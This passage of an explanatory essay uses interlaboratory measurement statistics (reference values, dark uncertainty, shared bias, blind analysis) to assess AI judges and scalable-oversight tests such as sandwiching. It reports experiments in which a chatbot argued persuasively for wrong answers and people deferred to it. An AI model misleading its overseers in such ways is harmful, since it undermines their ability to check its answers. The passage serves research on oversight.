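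A working group first decides which laboratories are qualified to contribute to the reference value, based on their record in that kind of measurement. If it does this before anyone circulates samples, it cannot choose laboratories based on their results. CCQM also wants the group to review the list after the results arrive, which weakens this protection. A team that copies the procedure should keep the original list and explain any change.

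The coordinator checks that the samples are similar enough and sends them out. Each laboratory returns a value and a standard uncertainty. The group plots these and looks for anomalies, for instance by dividing each result's distance from the median by its stated uncertainty. It then asks the laboratories concerned to look for mistakes, such as transcription errors. At this stage, even a result far from the others stays in the calculation unless someone finds an actual error or the laboratory withdraws it.

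Metrologists differ on what to do with an outlier that nobody can explain. CCQM allows automatic rejection when calculating the reference value, provided that the outlier test uses a confidence level of at least 99% and removes no more than 20% of the results. *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) describes a free web tool for combining laboratories' results, which has a stricter guiding principle that no result should be set aside without a substantive, documented cause. The stricter rule suits alignment research better, because the only reviewer to reject an argument may be careless or may be the only one who has seen the flaw.

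Next, the group tests whether the results are consistent with their stated uncertainties and chooses a formula, or estimator, for the reference value. CCQM asks the group to weigh both the statistics and the chemistry in its discussion, and advises against treating any test as an automatic rule. If the laboratories disagree severely, CCQM recommends not assigning a reference value and investigating the cause.

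### Five laboratories and several answers

Suppose five laboratories report 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.9, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. The standard estimator for consistent results is the weighted mean, which gives more weight to laboratories with smaller uncertainties:

*x̄* = Σ*wᵢxᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = 1/*uᵢ*²

The standard uncertainty of the weighted mean is 1/√Σ*wᵢ*. The five weights are equal here, so the weighted mean is the ordinary mean, 10.3, and its uncertainty is 0.1/√5, or 0.045.

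The chi-squared test compares the scatter of the results with the scatter that the stated uncertainties predict:

χ² = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² / *uᵢ*²

If the *n* laboratories differ only by random errors of the stated size, χ² will average about *n* − 1, which is 4 here, and will exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. The squared deviations add up to 0.5, and dividing by 0.1² gives a χ² of 50. The stated uncertainties cannot explain this much scatter, so the uncertainty of 0.045 is far too small.

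The oldest remedy keeps the weighted mean and multiplies its uncertainty by the Birge ratio, √(χ²/(*n* − 1)). In the example, the ratio is √12.5, or about 3.5, which raises the uncertainty to 0.16. The method assumes that every laboratory understated its uncertainty by the same factor, which CCQM notes is rarely accurate in chemistry and biology.

Another option is the median, 10.2, which would stay the same if the last laboratory had reported 1,000. Its standard uncertainty is

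*u* = 1.483 × MAD × √(π/2*n*)

where MAD is the median distance of the results from their own median. The distances are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so the MAD is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.08. The median ignores the stated uncertainties, and for well-behaved results it is less precise than the mean.

A random-effects model treats the extra scatter as a quantity to estimate. It describes each result as

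*xᵢ* = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ

where μ is the value that everyone is trying to measure, εᵢ is an error of the size that the laboratory stated, and λᵢ is a further error particular to that laboratory. The standard deviation of the λᵢ is τ. DerSimonian and Laird's estimate of it, which medical researchers use widely for combining trials, is

τ² = (χ² − (*n* − 1)) / (Σ*wᵢ* − Σ*wᵢ*²/Σ*wᵢ*)

or zero if this is negative. In the example, τ² is (50 − 4)/(500 − 100) = 0.115, so τ is 0.34, more than three times the uncertainty that each laboratory stated. The random-effects mean is a weighted mean with new weights of 1/(*uᵢ*² + τ²). It is again 10.3, with an uncertainty of √(0.125/5), or 0.16.

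So far the weighted mean and the random-effects mean agree. Now suppose the last laboratory still reports 10.9 but claims an uncertainty of 0.02. Its original weight is now 25 times that of each other laboratory.

| Estimator | All laboratories state 0.1 | The last laboratory states 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, stated uncertainties only | 10.30 ± 0.045 | 10.80 ± 0.019 |
| Weighted mean with the Birge ratio | 10.30 ± 0.16 | 10.80 ± 0.13 |
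| Median | 10.20 ± 0.08 | 10.20 ± 0.08 |
| Random-effects mean | 10.30 ± 0.16 | 10.30 ± 0.23 |

The weighted mean jumps to 10.80, far from any of the other four laboratories' values, and the Birge ratio widens the uncertainty without changing the mean. In the random-effects mean, τ² is much larger than any of the stated variances, so the five weights stay almost equal. This protects the result from a laboratory that understates its uncertainty. Near-equal weights would be a disadvantage if the last laboratory had a far better method, but the group would need evidence of that from outside the comparison.

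The random-effects uncertainty in the last row is not very reliable. CCQM uses a different formula, based on the observed deviations, that gives 0.16 in both columns. Five results are too few to estimate τ well, and Koepke and colleagues consider the DerSimonian-Laird procedure most appropriate for ten or more results. Their tool also offers a Bayesian version and a method that pools the laboratories' probability distributions. They warn that it would be "statistical malpractice" to try all three and keep the most agreeable answer.

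In a real comparison, the group would contact the last laboratory before choosing any of these estimators. Without its result, the mean is 10.15 and χ² is 5 on 3 degrees of freedom, which is compatible with the stated uncertainties. But this doesn't show that the laboratory is wrong, because removing the most distant result always makes the others look more consistent.

### Degrees of equivalence

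The final step is to say how far each laboratory is from the reference value. Its degree of equivalence consists of the difference *dᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *x*ᵣ, where *x*ᵣ is the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference at 95% confidence, usually 2*u*(*dᵢ*). Because the laboratory's own result helped to determine the reference value, the two are correlated:

*u*²(*dᵢ*) = *u*²(*xᵢ*) + *u*²(*x*ᵣ) − 2cov(*xᵢ*, *x*ᵣ)

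In the original example, the last laboratory is 0.6 above the reference value. If the weighted-mean formula uses only the stated uncertainties, the 95% uncertainty of this difference is 0.18, and the laboratory is clearly discrepant. With the random-effects model, the total variance of a single result becomes 0.1² + 0.115 and the 95% uncertainty of the difference becomes 0.63, so the same laboratory appears consistent with the rest.

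Much of the extra scatter in this calculation comes from the last laboratory's own result, which makes that result look less discrepant. One remedy is to compare each laboratory with a consensus of the others, an option that Koepke and colleagues include in their tool. The random-effects mean of the first four laboratories is 10.15, and the last is 0.75 above it with a 95% uncertainty of 0.29, so it is discrepant again. For the same reason, a team that compares a new AI judge with a panel's consensus should leave that judge out of the consensus.

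The group can also compare laboratories in pairs, so that the results don't depend on the choice of reference value. But if two laboratories differ, the group still can't tell from the difference which of them is wrong.

With a σₚ of 0.2, the last laboratory would receive a *z*-score of 3. This score overstates the evidence against the laboratory because the reference value has a variance of 0.025, which is 63% of σₚ². Under Thompson and colleagues' rule, the organiser should not issue scores.

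### Dark uncertainty

In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) gave that name to scatter that laboratories' stated uncertainties don't explain. In both routine analyses and key comparisons, they found that the uncertainties chemists had calculated by the GUM approach were generally much smaller than the scatter between laboratories for the same methods.

Thompson and Ellison's brief *Dark uncertainty* (2012) includes a comparison of measurements of lead in tuna. Based on the participants' stated uncertainties, their results should have had a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million. The observed figure was 0.122, about four times as large, even after discounting outliers. Thompson and Ellison acknowledge that only a modest number of such studies exist, but in all those they reviewed, uncertainty was underestimated more often than overestimated.

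Even the best national laboratories can report results that differ by more than their stated uncertainties would explain. Koepke and colleagues reanalyse a key comparison in which six institutes measured PCB 28, an industrial pollutant, in sediment. The results ranged from 31.9 to 35.8 nanograms per gram, with a standard deviation of 1.48, while the median stated uncertainty was 0.545. A weighted mean would give 33.3 with an uncertainty of only 0.18. The DerSimonian-Laird, Bayesian and pooling methods all give 33.6, with uncertainties of 0.77, 0.79 and 1.55 respectively.

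When measurements disagree, the cause can be hard to find. Physicists have measured the gravitational constant in hundreds of experiments, including Henry Cavendish's in 1798, and their results still differ by far more than the stated uncertainties suggest. In one attempt to explain this, researchers moved a torsion balance from Sèvres in France to Gaithersburg in Maryland.

For chemistry, Thompson and Ellison suggest several explanations. When an analyst measures pesticide in food, the uncertainties of the weights, volumes and instrument readings can add up to 1.5–2%, but this total leaves out how much pesticide the solvent failed to extract, which may matter far more. Analysts also tend to estimate their precision on finely ground, well-mixed samples that are easier to measure than those their customers send. And customers may prefer the laboratory that claims the smallest uncertainty.

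AI evaluators have similar reasons to understate their uncertainties. A team that reports only the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a catch rate accounts for the choice of test items, but not for the wording of the prompt, the choice of reviewers or the way it selected the arguments. If five teams did this and their results varied more than their standard errors could explain, τ would give a first estimate of the uncertainty they had omitted.

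Extra scatter can also occur because the participants measured different things. CCQM gives the example of real differences between the samples that laboratories receive. Similarly, two teams may test the same AI method on different arguments or with different definitions of "fatal". The random-effects mean is then an average over several measurands.

### An error that all laboratories share

Suppose a contaminated calibration solution adds 0.5 to all five results, so that the laboratories report 10.5, 10.6, 10.7, 10.8 and 11.4. The mean rises to 10.8. Every distance from the mean stays the same, and so do χ², the Birge ratio, τ, the uncertainty of 0.16 and all the degrees of equivalence. The reference value is now wrong by more than three times its standard uncertainty, and there is no sign of the error in the data.

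The random-effects model cannot correct a bias that the laboratories share, because it assumes their additional errors are centred on zero. If they are centred on 0.5, the calculation includes that 0.5 in its estimate of μ. No statistical procedure can detect such a bias from the results alone, so Koepke and colleagues require evidence, before anyone combines the results, that the methods as a group are roughly centred on the true value. This is doubtful for some quantities. For example, antibody-based tests for vitamin D may read persistently high or low, depending on the antibody.

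The stated uncertainty can still account for a shared bias if there is outside information about its size. If earlier checks by a different method suggest a shared error with a standard uncertainty of 0.3, the total becomes √(0.16² + 0.3²), or 0.34. Most of that figure then comes from the checks rather than the five laboratories.

### When the results are categories

These formulas apply to quantities, and Thompson and colleagues limit their protocol to results on a numerical scale. Most labels in alignment research are categories, but a catch rate is a quantity, so teams can combine their estimates of it much as chemists combine measurements of lead.

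Proportions near 0% or 100% can distort the weighted mean. If a team catches 20 out of 20 flawed arguments, its calculated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, so its result gets infinite weight. Koepke and colleagues advise converting values near a natural limit to another scale before combining them. One option is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), although a result of exactly 100% needs a small adjustment first because its log-odds are infinite.

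A catch rate does not determine the verdict on any single argument. Suppose the team codes "sound" as 0, "flawed data" as 1 and "flawed statistics" as 2. If half the reviewers choose 0 and half choose 2, the average is 1, or "flawed data", which no reviewer chose. The current ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022) extends proficiency testing to categories and expert opinion, as long as there is a reference value or a consensus to compare the opinions with. It cautions that some categorical results may have no statistical model. It also allows the uncertainty of a certified category to be expressed as a probability.

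The obvious consensus on a category is the most common verdict, but the share of votes is not the probability that the verdict is correct. Suppose 20% of arguments are flawed and five reviewers are each right 80% of the time, on sound and flawed arguments alike. If their errors are independent, the odds that an argument is flawed after *a* votes for "flawed" and *b* for "sound" are

(0.2/0.8) × (0.8/0.2)^(*a* − *b*)

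After a 3–2 vote for "flawed", the probability that the verdict is correct is 50%. It rises to 94% after a 4–1 vote and 99.6% after a unanimous one. But if all five reviewers rely on the same rule of thumb and so always make the same mistakes, their five votes are only as informative as one, and the probability is 50%. We can't tell from five identical votes whether 99.6% or 50% is the right figure.

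Categories also have a counterpart to dark uncertainty. One measure of variation is the chance that two votes drawn at random (with replacement) differ, which is 1 − Σ*pₖ*², where *pₖ* is the share of votes for category *k*. Suppose nine of ten reviewers on one panel call an argument flawed, but only three of ten on another do. The variation is 0.18 within the first panel and 0.42 within the second, an average of 0.30. For all 20 votes together it is 0.48. The difference of 0.18, or 38% of the total, is variation between the panels, whereas chance alone would produce about 5% on average. The team should find out why the panels differ before it combines their votes into a 12–8 majority.

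## How consensus values go wrong

Thompson, in *On matrix reference materials characterised by proficiency test* (2016), divides a laboratory's result into four parts: the true value *T*, a bias *B* common to all the laboratories, a bias *bᵢ* peculiar to that laboratory, and random variation *eᵢ*:

*xᵢ* = *T* + *B* + *bᵢ* + *eᵢ*

For a panel of reviewers, *eᵢ* is how much one reviewer's verdict changes between Monday and Friday, *bᵢ* might be that reviewer's strictness, and *B* could come from a statistical mistake that none of the reviewers has learned to recognise.

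Averaging shrinks only the last two parts. If the laboratories' own biases have a standard deviation of σ_b, their random errors have a standard deviation of σₑ, and each of *n* laboratories takes *m* readings, the standard error of the overall average is

√((σ_b² + σₑ²/*m*) / *n*)

Suppose σ_b is 0.3, σₑ is 0.4 and *B* is 0.2. With 25 laboratories taking one reading each, the standard error is 0.1. Four readings each would reduce it to 0.07, and spreading the same hundred readings over a hundred laboratories would reduce it to 0.05. The average is 0.2 too high in every case.

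Thompson holds that nobody can know the size of *B*, because nobody knows *T*. In a few cases, though, scientists later obtained a much better value and could see how wrong the earlier consensus was.

### The speed of light

In 1935 Michelson, Pease and Pearson published a speed of light of 299,774 km/s, based on almost 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror in California. Anderson, using electrically modulated light, obtained 299,771 in 1937 and 299,776 in 1941. Hüttel used a similar technique and got 299,771 in 1940. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence in 1942 and recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. The modern value, exact by definition since 1983, is 299,792.458 km/s (Beauchemin and Staley 2026, *Uncertainty*). Birge's value was 16.5 km/s too low, about four times his stated uncertainty.

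The results had agreed suspiciously well. With the usual uncertainties for the four measurements (6, 15, 10 and 14 km/s), χ² is 0.13 on 3 degrees of freedom, and a value that small would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Two of the four measurements were Anderson's own, which may explain some of the agreement. But Birge, looking back in 1957, counted eight results, from six investigators using four different methods, that agreed about twice as well as their stated errors predicted.

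He explained that a new precision experiment has many faults, which at first put its result far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and corrects faults until the result is close to the accepted value, then stops. Suppose the true value is 299,792 km/s and an apparatus has two faults, one that lowers the result by 30 km/s and another that lowers it by 15. The first result is 299,747. The physicist corrects for the larger fault and gets 299,777. This is within 1 km/s of Birge's value, so she publishes. If the accepted value had been 299,792, the same result would have looked 15 km/s too low, and she would have gone on to find the second fault. Her one correction was genuine, so an auditor who checked it would find nothing wrong.

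Engineers found the mistake when they used the speed of light to measure distances by radar. During the Second World War, engineers working on Oboe, a British system that guided bombers by timing radar signals, noticed systematic discrepancies that mostly disappeared when they used a higher speed. After the war, Carl Aslakson compared distances from an American radar system with ground surveys. A speed that is 16.5 km/s too low makes a 300 km distance appear about 16 metres too short. Aslakson looked for faults in the equipment and the calculations, and only as a last resort calculated the speed from the surveyed distances. In 1949 he published a value of 299,792.4 km/s. An independent analysis by Mary Jane Camplair at the Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s, and new laboratory measurements gave similar values.

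Teams that test AI judges can easily repeat the physicists' mistake. If a team keeps revising a judge model's prompt until the model's verdicts match the panel's, the final agreement partly results from the team's choice of when to stop.

### Uncertainties that are too small

Part of the surprise about the speed of light came from the stated uncertainties. Birge calculated the 6 km/s figure for the 1935 result after separating the "good" observations from the "bad". All the observations together had a standard deviation of 13.3 km/s, which would put the modern value only 1.4 standard deviations away.

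Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), measured how common such overconfidence was. They counted how often better values later fell outside physicists' 98% confidence intervals, which should happen 2% of the time. It happened for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. If errors are normally distributed, a share of 14% means that the true standard deviation was about 1.6 times the stated one, and 57% means that it was about four times the stated one.

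In *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961), W. J. Youden, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, observed that results from two laboratories almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors. He concluded that a laboratory's error estimate was as poor a guide to its result's accuracy as "the neatness of the laboratory".

The problem persists. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty, √(*uᵢ*² + *uⱼ*²).

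| Measurements | Pairs that differ by more than 5 combined uncertainties | Combined uncertainties needed to cover 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory studies | 12% | 9.0 |
| Key comparisons between national laboratories | 6.2% | 5.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medical research | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Expected for a normal distribution | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

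National laboratories measuring important standards disagree more than particle physicists do. One possible reason is that participants in interlaboratory studies do not know the expected value or each other's results, whereas particle physicists usually know what earlier experiments found. Some of the closer agreement in particle physics may therefore be due to the effect Birge described.

Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor is only a partial remedy, because very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the national laboratories doubled all their stated uncertainties, 1.6% of pairs would still differ by more than five times the doubled uncertainty.

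### The gravitational constant

Measurements of the gravitational constant, *G*, at least disagree visibly. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, used sixteen measurements of *G* in 2018 and again in 2022. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates a χ² of 196 for them on 15 degrees of freedom, so they scatter about 3.6 times as much as their stated uncertainties predict. CODATA multiplies the uncertainties by 3.9 so that every result lies within twice its enlarged uncertainty of the recommended value. This warns users about the disagreement but doesn't explain it.

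Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues looked for an explanation by repeating one of the sixteen measurements, a French one whose result was higher than most (*Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, 2026). They used the original balance, in which heavy cylinders attract lighter ones hanging from a thin metal strip, twisting the strip. NIST gives their result as 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², 0.0235% below the French one. It is also closer to CODATA's recommended value, according to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*. The same apparatus therefore gave incompatible results in two laboratories, and the experiment did not establish why.

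Comparisons within the new experiment may offer a clue. The researchers used copper masses and then sapphire ones. With each, they measured the force both by letting the strip twist and by applying a voltage to hold it still. NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but Kumar calculates that the four combinations of material and technique scatter 2.9 times as much as their reported uncertainties predict. He also finds that the torque, or twisting force, was about 1.9 piconewton-metres higher when the strip could move. This difference was about the same for both materials, although gravity's torque on the copper was more than twice as large. A calibration error of a fixed percentage would have produced a much larger difference for copper, so a constant offset somewhere in the apparatus fits the data better. A laboratory using only one of the two techniques could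 not have noticed this offset.

### Two groups with one average

A consensus can also combine groups that were reporting different things. Thompson and colleagues describe a test round whose 65 results had a mean of 95.7 parts per million but two peaks, a small one near 78.6 and a larger one near 101.5. The organiser had just changed the chemical form in which participants were to report their results, and some had apparently kept using the old one. The molecular masses of the two forms differ by a factor of 1.35, and the peaks by a factor of 1.29. These ratios were close enough for the organiser to accept the larger peak as correct.

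The mean's standard error was 14.5/√65, or 1.8, so the mean was more than three standard errors below the accepted value. More participants would have made the mean look even more precise. The same could happen if the team with the thousand arguments changed its definition of "fatal" halfway through and some reviewers missed the message. The team could tell the two groups apart only if it had recorded which instructions each reviewer used.

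### Test samples and patients' blood

More than 7,000 clinical laboratories subscribe to proficiency tests run by the College of American Pathologists (CAP). Manufacturers usually make test samples by turning large batches of donated plasma into serum, purifying it and adding substances back, some of non-human origin. An instrument may respond differently to this product than to a patient's serum. Chemists call a sample commutable if methods respond to it as they do to patient samples.

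CAP illustrates the problem with a laboratory whose result is 20 mg/dL away from the reference value. Random error explains about 5 mg/dL of the difference. The other 15 could come from faulty calibration, which would also affect patients' results, or from the processed serum, which would not. The laboratory can't tell which, and if it adjusts its instrument by 15 mg/dL when the serum caused the difference, it will introduce an error into every patient's result.

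CAP normally avoids this problem by comparing each laboratory only with others that use the same method, assuming that the processed serum affects all those laboratories equally. But this comparison cannot reveal an error in the method. So in 2003 CAP sent out pooled human serum, frozen without additives so that it would behave like a patient's, and had reference laboratories measure it as well.

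The sample's reference value for sodium was 140.7 mmol/L. Three groups of instruments averaged about 5 to 6 mmol/L higher, beyond CAP's acceptance limit of 4 mmol/L. When graded against the reference value, 48%, 88% and 76% of the laboratories in these groups failed. The usual grading compared each laboratory with its peers, so a laboratory in one of these groups that reported exactly 140.7 would have failed for being 5 or 6 mmol/L below them, while those that shared the error passed. Only the usual grading counted for accreditation, so laboratories had no official reason to prefer the correct answer.

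Commutability matters as much for arguments with deliberately inserted flaws. Suppose judge A catches 90% of inserted flaws but only 50% of the flaws researchers make by accident, perhaps because inserted flaws interrupt the style of the text. Judge B catches 70% of both. A test with inserted flaws would select judge A, even though judge B is better at catching accidental flaws.

### Running out of methods

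Chemists tend to abandon inferior methods, which usually makes their results more accurate. But Thompson points out that once only one procedure remains in use, nobody can test it for bias.

In CAP's magnesium results, the reference value was 1.90 mg/dL, and all but one of the 25 groups had average errors between −0.1 and 0.2. The remaining group, the only one to use a particular reagent, was 0.4 too high. If this reagent had been cheaper and every laboratory had adopted it, the consensus would have been about 2.3, the laboratories would have agreed with each other, and all of them could have passed. Similarly, if every safety team adopts the same judge model, comparisons between teams will no longer reveal that model's mistakes.

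### The defence of consensus

These failures do not make consensus a poor method in general. CAP's 2003 survey largely supports Thompson and colleagues' report that consensus values usually fall close to independent ones. Across the 16 substances with a reference value, 364 of 418 group averages were within 10% of it, and two substances, bilirubin and creatinine, accounted for 37 of the 54 exceptions. (The 10% threshold is generous for some substances. All 29 sodium groups met it, including those with an error too large for CAP's own limit.)

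Thompson goes further in defending consensus values, arguing that a clear consensus is either effectively unbiased or reflects an unknown bias that all the participants share. Chemists look for sources of bias when they validate a method and remove those they find. Thompson thinks they should then treat the common bias as zero for practical purposes if methods based on different physical principles converge on one value and nobody has evidence or a well-founded suspicion of a shared error. He adds that certifying a reference material through several laboratories has the same weakness, and that chemists most often discover hidden biases through proficiency tests.

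Four different methods converged on a wrong value for the speed of light, but this is not a counterexample, because those physicists knew what their colleagues had found. Participants in a proficiency test do not know each other's results, and the organiser discloses the reference value only after the deadline, so they cannot stop looking for errors when they reach it. Thompson also notes that certifiers often send discrepant results back for checking. They include a laboratory's revised result if it is closer to the others and ignore it if it is further away. This reintroduces Birge's problem, and anyone who asks the outlying reviewers on a panel to reconsider should expect the same effect.

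Thompson's argument therefore depends on several conditions. Each method must have been validated well enough to remove its known biases. The methods must rest on different principles, and their results must agree. Participants must report without knowing the expected answer. The results must form a single peak, and an expert must have studied them, because Thompson considers a bare consensus "grossly insufficient".

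Suppose the team asks ten language models to judge its thousand arguments. The team can easily keep the models from seeing each other's verdicts, which is harder with human experts who meet at conferences. It can also hide the human panel's verdicts, although a model may have learned from its training data what most researchers believe. If each judge estimates a quantity, such as the share of flawed arguments, the team can also easily check whether the estimates have a single peak.

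The other conditions are much harder to meet. A chemist can validate a method for lead by adding a known amount of lead to a sample. The closest equivalent for a judge model is to insert known flaws into the text it judges, but these may not be commutable with real flaws. Ten models that learned from similar text and similar human feedback are closer to ten copies of one instrument than to ten instruments that work on different physical principles. Changing the prompt is more like changing the operator than changing the instrument.

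A team that relies on AI judges has no good reason to assume the judges' shared bias is zero. Under Thompson's rule, doubters can object if they have a well-founded suspicion, and the judges' similar training is grounds for one. To include the bias in its uncertainty estimate instead, the team needs outside evidence of how large the bias is.

### Independent checks

A method that works on a different principle can provide such evidence. For arguments, this could mean rerunning the data analysis, repeating the experiment on another model or checking a mathematical step with a proof checker. Each can expose mistakes that a person or model would miss even when reading the text carefully.

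Bailey explains why even this cannot rule out every error. Researchers can never change all the equipment, theory and people at once, and a small bias may go unnoticed because it falls within the expected uncertainty. Some causes are also hard to imagine in advance. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle. Better monitoring then revealed odd variations in the accelerator's magnetic field, and investigators traced them to current leaking from an electric railway.

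An independent reference value allows a more direct check. CAP needed one good sample and one to five reference laboratories per substance to find errors that affected hundreds of instruments. One sample was enough because an instrument that reads sodium 6 mmol/L too high for one patient will probably do so for the next. Arguments vary more, so the team would need many. If specialists settled 100 randomly chosen arguments and found the consensus wrong on 10, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. At a week per argument, this would take one specialist about two years.

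### Blind analysis

Blind analysis addresses the problem that Birge identified. Researchers hide the result from themselves until they have finished correcting for errors, so they cannot stop correcting when they reach the value they expect.

According to NIST's account of the gravitational experiment, Stephan Schlamminger, who led it, worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one. His colleague Patrick Abbott therefore subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. This made every value of *G* the team calculated wrong by an unknown amount. The researchers could still compare runs, but they couldn't tell how close their results were to the French value.

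In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, so he put it off. He read out the number at a conference in July 2024. To match the French result, it had to be negative and fairly large. It was negative, but too large. Without the envelope, he might have stopped correcting for errors once the two results agreed.

The team then spent two more years on analysis before publishing. Blinding cannot keep bias out of corrections that researchers make after they know the answer, so a report of a blinded study should list those corrections separately.

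Physicists at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, used a more elaborate version to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. An outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional secret shift. The groups removed these shifts only after all six had finalised their results, and learned the true clock rate only after deciding to publish.

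A team can't add a secret number to verdicts of "sound" and "flawed", but it can hide other information. If it is comparing its own judge with three rivals, a colleague can replace all four names with random letters. The team then decides which arguments to exclude, how to treat unclear answers and when the analysis is finished before learning which letter is its own judge. The colleague should pass on only the verdicts, because this works less well if the team can recognise its judge's writing style.

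Blinding removes the influence of expectations but not other shared errors. The laboratories in CAP's survey did not know the correct sodium value, yet whole groups of them erred in the same direction.

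## Testing a method on proxy tasks with known answers

A team with no answer key for its thousand arguments can test its method on other tasks that have one. It hides the answers from both the method and the people operating it, runs the method as it would on the real arguments, and then uses the answers to score the results. This can reveal systematic errors that measuring agreement between judges would miss, but only errors that the method makes on the proxy task.

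Leike (2023) explained in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, why good proxy tasks are hard to find. The task should come from real use, so that the result applies outside the laboratory. It should be too hard for people to judge unaided, since otherwise they wouldn't need the method. It must also have an answer that somebody knows. A real task that people cannot judge usually has no known answer, so every proxy compromises on at least one of these requirements.

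Leike recommends a solution that he credits to another researcher. A person or another model takes a real answer from an AI system and writes a second version with a subtle flaw. Each evaluator sees only one version, and a random half of the evaluators get help from AI. The researchers know where the flaw is, so they can count how often each group finds it. In an earlier experiment with summaries, people who read AI-written critiques found more flaws than people who did not.

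A member of the audience raised the problem of commutability, because evaluators might detect the editing instead of the flaw. The team could check for this by also making harmless edits to some sound arguments. Suppose a judge model flags 80% of the arguments with planted flaws, 10% of the untouched originals and 50% of the harmlessly edited ones. Comparing the flawed arguments only with the originals would overstate the judge's ability to detect flaws, because 40 of the 70 percentage points between them come from detecting edits.

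### Sandwiching and the baseline of deferring to the model

In sandwiching, researchers choose questions that experts can answer and most people cannot. Non-experts judge an AI model's answers with the help of an oversight method, and researchers use the experts' answers to measure how often the non-experts were right. The method is called sandwiching because the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. Leike points out that it works only for tasks on which researchers have experts they can trust.

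In an early trial by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could question a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right on factual questions. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

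That strategy can score higher than either people or the model alone, even if people never evaluate the model's answers. Suppose people know the answers to 30% of two-way questions and guess the rest, which gives them 65% on their own. The model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not people know the answer. If people use the model's answers only where they would have guessed, the combined score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. The advantage over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question that people know the answer to.

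Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and an artificial language called Lojban. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Each of the 192 participants got four questions, and the model answered exactly three of them correctly. Participants were right on 55% of questions before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. If they had accepted the model's answer every time, they would have scored 75%.

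The published counts help explain the loss of those four points. Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and participants answered 72 of these 192 questions (38%) correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had less to detect. Given that 38% rate, an overall score of 71% implies that participants rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers.

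In general, if a model is right with probability *q*, and people correct a share *d* of its wrong answers and overturn a share *f* of its right ones, their accuracy is

*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*d*

This is higher than *q* only if *q* is below *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 68% for the participants in this experiment. Doing better than deferring to the model therefore gets harder as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, people who still corrected 38% of its errors would have to overturn fewer than 2% of its correct answers to be more accurate than the model alone.

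Average accuracy may be the wrong goal for a safety team, which might accept many false alarms to catch one disastrous answer. Deferring to the model catches none of its errors. A report should therefore give *d* and *f* separately, as well as the comparison with deferring.

Half of the participants had first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but their overall advantage, 73% against 69%, was not statistically reliable. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent up to about 20 minutes per question researching the model's answer online. Those who also received the model's suggestions for checking its answer scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

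*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cautions that these results concern two simple methods and provide little evidence about AI-assisted oversight in general. It recommends that future tests include the comparison with deferring and check whether a method keeps working as questions get harder and models get better.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a flawed argument because of an awkward sentence and never notice the flaw. The verdict counts as correct, but the judge will miss the same flaw in a better-written argument. To detect this, a test needs an answer key that records what is wrong with each argument.

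In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled such keys by having experts mark the errors in solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. They then asked AI models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and what was wrong with it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o judged whether solutions were flawed about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at identifying the error, a difference that a test of those judgments alone would have missed.

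The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a computer program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts in only 26%. The low human score suggests that the answer key may be ambiguous, since programmers could reasonably describe different faults. An AI model decided whether each description matched the expert's, which is another possible source of error. A team using this kind of test should have people check a sample of those decisions.

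These data also allow sandwiching with a weak AI model in place of the non-experts. According to Recchia and colleagues, this requires gold labels, a weak judge, and a model that is better than the judge but still makes mistakes. Model judges are cheap enough to use in thousands of trials, but they may not have the biases people showed in the other experiments.

### Debate and the incentive to tell the truth

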